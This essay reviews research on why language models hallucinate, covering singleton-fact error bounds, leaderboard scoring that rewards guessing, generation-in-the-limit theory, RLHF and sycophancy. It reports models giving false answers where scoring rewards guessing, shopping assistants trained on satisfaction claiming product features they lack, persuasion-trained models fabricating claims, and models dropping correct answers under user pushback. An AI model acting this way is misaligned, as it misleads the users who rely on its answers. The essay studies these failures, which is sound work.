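Abstaining well also takes memory, because the model has to identify which questions it can answer. Wang and colleagues mostly don't count this memory. In their example, a model with 160 bits can store the answers to 48 out of 5,000 questions, and it would make no errors if it answered only those. But recording which 48 questions those are would take about 387 bits, more than twice the 160 bits used for the answers.

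## False but fluent answers that need no bottleneck

Even a model with unlimited width and memory would be asked about facts that its training text never mentions. If it answers in the style of that text, some of its answers will be fluent and false. Other causes of false answers that don't involve limited capacity are training on human approval and the way developers score models.

### Facts that appear only once

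In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) linked a model's errors to the number of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Put in words, a model that matches the statistics of its training text gives wrong answers about such facts at least about as often as the text mentions them only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

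error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of questions with responses in the training text, s is the share of them that are the only answer to their question, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, E is 364, and the third term is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model that answers new questions of the same kind gets at least 18% of them wrong.

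The share of facts that appear only once in the text indicates how much the text leaves out. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. If one in five birthdays in the text belongs to someone mentioned only once, about one in five new questions will concern someone the text never mentions. For these people, the model can only guess among 365 dates.

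The model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training text. But it would then say this more often than it appears in the text, making it a worse predictor of text. δ measures this mismatch. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability in the model and their frequency in real text. If the two differ, multiplying all those probabilities by a suitable common factor and rescaling the rest would lower the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small.

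This trades truth for fluency, if fluency means matching the distribution of human writing. It occurs even when every sentence in the training text is true, and the proof doesn't depend on width, transformers or predicting one token at a time. The limit comes from finite data, since a perfect predictor with endless error-free text would make no errors. The bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely agree with the theory.

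The bound explains some error rates better than others. Texts mention most national capitals many times, so s is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Texts also mention most books and articles repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references.

A more general version of the theorem allows for such cases. It treats a model as a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and tests it on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. For a calibrated model with many possible wrong answers, the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of misclassification. Misclassification can result from missing data or from a model's inability to represent the distinction. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't use earlier context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind"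 after "completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. A representational bottleneck would be a limitation of this second kind, causing errors about facts that the text did supply.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by choosing models for their scores on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining. Nine of the ten tests they examined from popular leaderboards gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

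Penalising errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

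In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested whether models respond to how their answers are scored. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Scoring stated in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
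|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini stops abstaining and its accuracy overtakes o4-mini's. Only about 9% of the answers it adds are correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the note. GPT-5-mini must therefore have had a fairly good signal of which questions it could answer, and that signal affected its output.

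Telling models how they will be scored does not make them use such signals well. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated rewards for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per error. All four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers then added a safeguard by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the prompt did not mention the scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it would have raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 if each error had lost one point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The experiment supports the claim that common tests discourage safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much of a released model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to do well on those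 tests.

### Avoiding errors and covering the language

A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it leaves out everything it could truthfully have said. The theory of language generation in the limit studies this tension without probabilities. An opponent secretly chooses a language, which here means any infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals the strings one at a time, and after each, an algorithm tries to produce a valid string it hasn't seen. The algorithm succeeds if it makes only a finite number of errors. It can be any function of the examples, so it has no width or memory limit.

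Suppose each language in the collection consists of the multiples of some number, and the examples so far are 12, 18 and 24. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. An algorithm that produces only multiples of 6 is always correct, but if the language is the multiples of 2, it misses two thirds of the valid numbers. An algorithm that produces any even number covers more of that language but makes errors if the language is the multiples of 6. Later examples identify the language in this collection, but in others no number of examples is enough.

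Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But for some collections, their algorithm covers only a vanishing share of the language. As Kalai and colleagues explain, the 2024 paper and later research established that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

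The tradeoff is milder if partial coverage is enough. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that works for every countable collection of languages. It makes only finitely many errors and, in the long run, covers at least half of the language. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang allow the algorithm to keep making errors forever and limit only their long-run rate. They prove that for every error rate above zero, some collection allows that rate but nothing lower. They also prove that for any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, there is a collection in which an algorithm can achieve both but improve on neither. In such a collection, the algorithm cannot lower its error rate by covering less of the language or increase its coverage by making more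 errors.

These new limits apply only to uncountable collections. There are only countably many computer programs, so any such collection includes languages that no program can recognise, and the exact rates therefore reveal little about real models. The theory also doesn't model questions or prompts, and it concerns truth only if we take the language to be the set of true statements. Still, it shows that a generator with no bottleneck sometimes cannot produce every valid output without also producing invalid ones.

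### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate highly. If false answers get high ratings, RLHF can make the model less truthful without any change to its architecture.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Each assistant had information about a product, and a user wanted a particular feature. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

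| Information given to the assistant | Claims before RLHF | Claims after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, more than 80% of the answers received the highest satisfaction rating. Because the training rewarded satisfaction, the experiment shows how much harm such a reward can do, but it doesn't measure how much harm ordinary RLHF does.

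Liang and colleagues tested whether the assistant still distinguished true claims from false ones by asking it multiple-choice questions about the products and treating its answer probabilities as its beliefs. An index equal to 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it.

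The index can't show whether the model became indifferent to its beliefs or only lowered its threshold for making a claim. Suppose the probabilities it assigns to claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it asserts every claim it considers more than 50% likely, the index is 0.13. If it asserts every claim it considers more than 5% likely, the index is 0.62, although its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. The table is compatible with a lower threshold, since the trained assistant still claims the feature most often when the product has it. In either case, the assistant retained much of the distinction but used it less.

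Comparisons of internal signals support the same conclusion. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the truth direction is very similar in models before and after post-training, and that a direction taken from one version can steer the other. The study did not test the shopping assistants, so we don't know whether rewarding satisfaction would also leave the direction largely unchanged.

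Rewarding persuasion has a similar effect on output. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. On one test with stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Preference training can also make a model worse at recognising its mistakes. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before this training and about 45% afterward. The remaining errors may have been harder to notice, which could explain part of the drop.

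Such behaviour also has sources other than preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering a user, at each stage of training in three families of open models. The stage before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers. One of their three tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user argues against it.

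| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two of the three families. Across all three tests, which also cover opinions and personal advice, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

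A model may change its answer because it gives more weight to the user or because it was less sure to begin with. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues separated the two by measuring the model's preference for its own answer before any user disagreed. All four pretrained models gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when the user said only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version changed its answer more often than its pretrained original, even at the same level of certainty. These results seem to conflict with the high rates after pretraining in the table, but the users in that test also supplied arguments and citations.

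When the objection named another answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. They could represent and express the right answer, since their answer probabilities had clearly favoured it a moment earlier, but post-training had taught them to comply.

### The structural objection

In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, not explained by incentives. They say a transformer always has to produce another token, so it cannot withhold an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has knowledge. Where the text is sparse, the model fills the gap with something coherent, and even "I don't know" is only another pattern of words it has learned.

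Their evidence is the Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. It let no false answers through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. They report that without the oracle, the model still gave false answers even when prompts or fine-tuning encouraged it to abstain.

The argument is strongest on missing facts. A model that has never read about someone can get their birthday from an external source, but not from being rewarded for honesty. Ackermann and Emanuilov are also right that incentives are not the whole cause, but Kalai and colleagues agree, since their theorem about pretraining doesn't involve grading. Leading models also score poorly when penalties are stated, which is another reason to doubt that changing the instructions is enough.

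The claim that a transformer cannot detect its own ignorance is much weaker. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and a model can learn to produce it in the right places. GPT-5-mini did so imperfectly but far better than chance. The success of the Licensing Oracle doesn't show what caused the errors either, because a filter that passes only confirmed answers would stop false ones whether they came from architecture, incentives or human carelessness.

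*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a related argument from the theory of computation, in which Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that no language model can agree with a computable true answer on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by combining a database and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because the two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer, including "I don't know".

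Neither version of the objection depends on the width of the hidden state. If transformers can only continue patterns, a transformer with a hidden state as wide as its vocabulary would have the same fault.

### What more width or different scoring would change

The accounts imply different results for a model that becomes wider while its training text stays the same. If limited width causes false answers, a wider model should make fewer errors about facts that the text states many times. If gaps in the data cause false answers, a wider model should still invent birthdays for people the text never mentions. Closer calibration would not help, because a smaller δ raises the lower bound. OpenAI likewise predicts in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that accuracy will not reach 100% at any model size, because some questions are unanswerable. Researchers with access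 to the training text could test the accounts by sorting a model's errors according to whether the relevant fact appeared never, once or often.

With the same weights, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% or 77% of the questions, depending on what the prompt said about credit. Changing only the scoring should have mattered little if the model lacked the capacity to separate truth from falsehood. Training rewards have similar effects. In *TruthRL* (2025), the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward had the highest accuracy but gave many false answers and lost the ability to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between correct and incorrect answers. Moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

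Scoring has much less effect on how many questions a model can answer correctly. When GPT-5-mini began to guess, its share of correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points. A bottleneck could therefore still limit how many answers a model knows, while scoring determines whether it guesses the rest.

An experiment that varied both model width and scoring could separate their effects. Researchers would train models of several widths on the same text, then fine-tune two copies of each, one with right-or-wrong scoring and one with a penalty for errors. If limited width is the main cause, false answers should become rarer in wider models under both kinds of scoring. If scoring is the main cause, the penalty should reduce false answers at every width, and the widest model trained without it should still guess when it lacks the answer.
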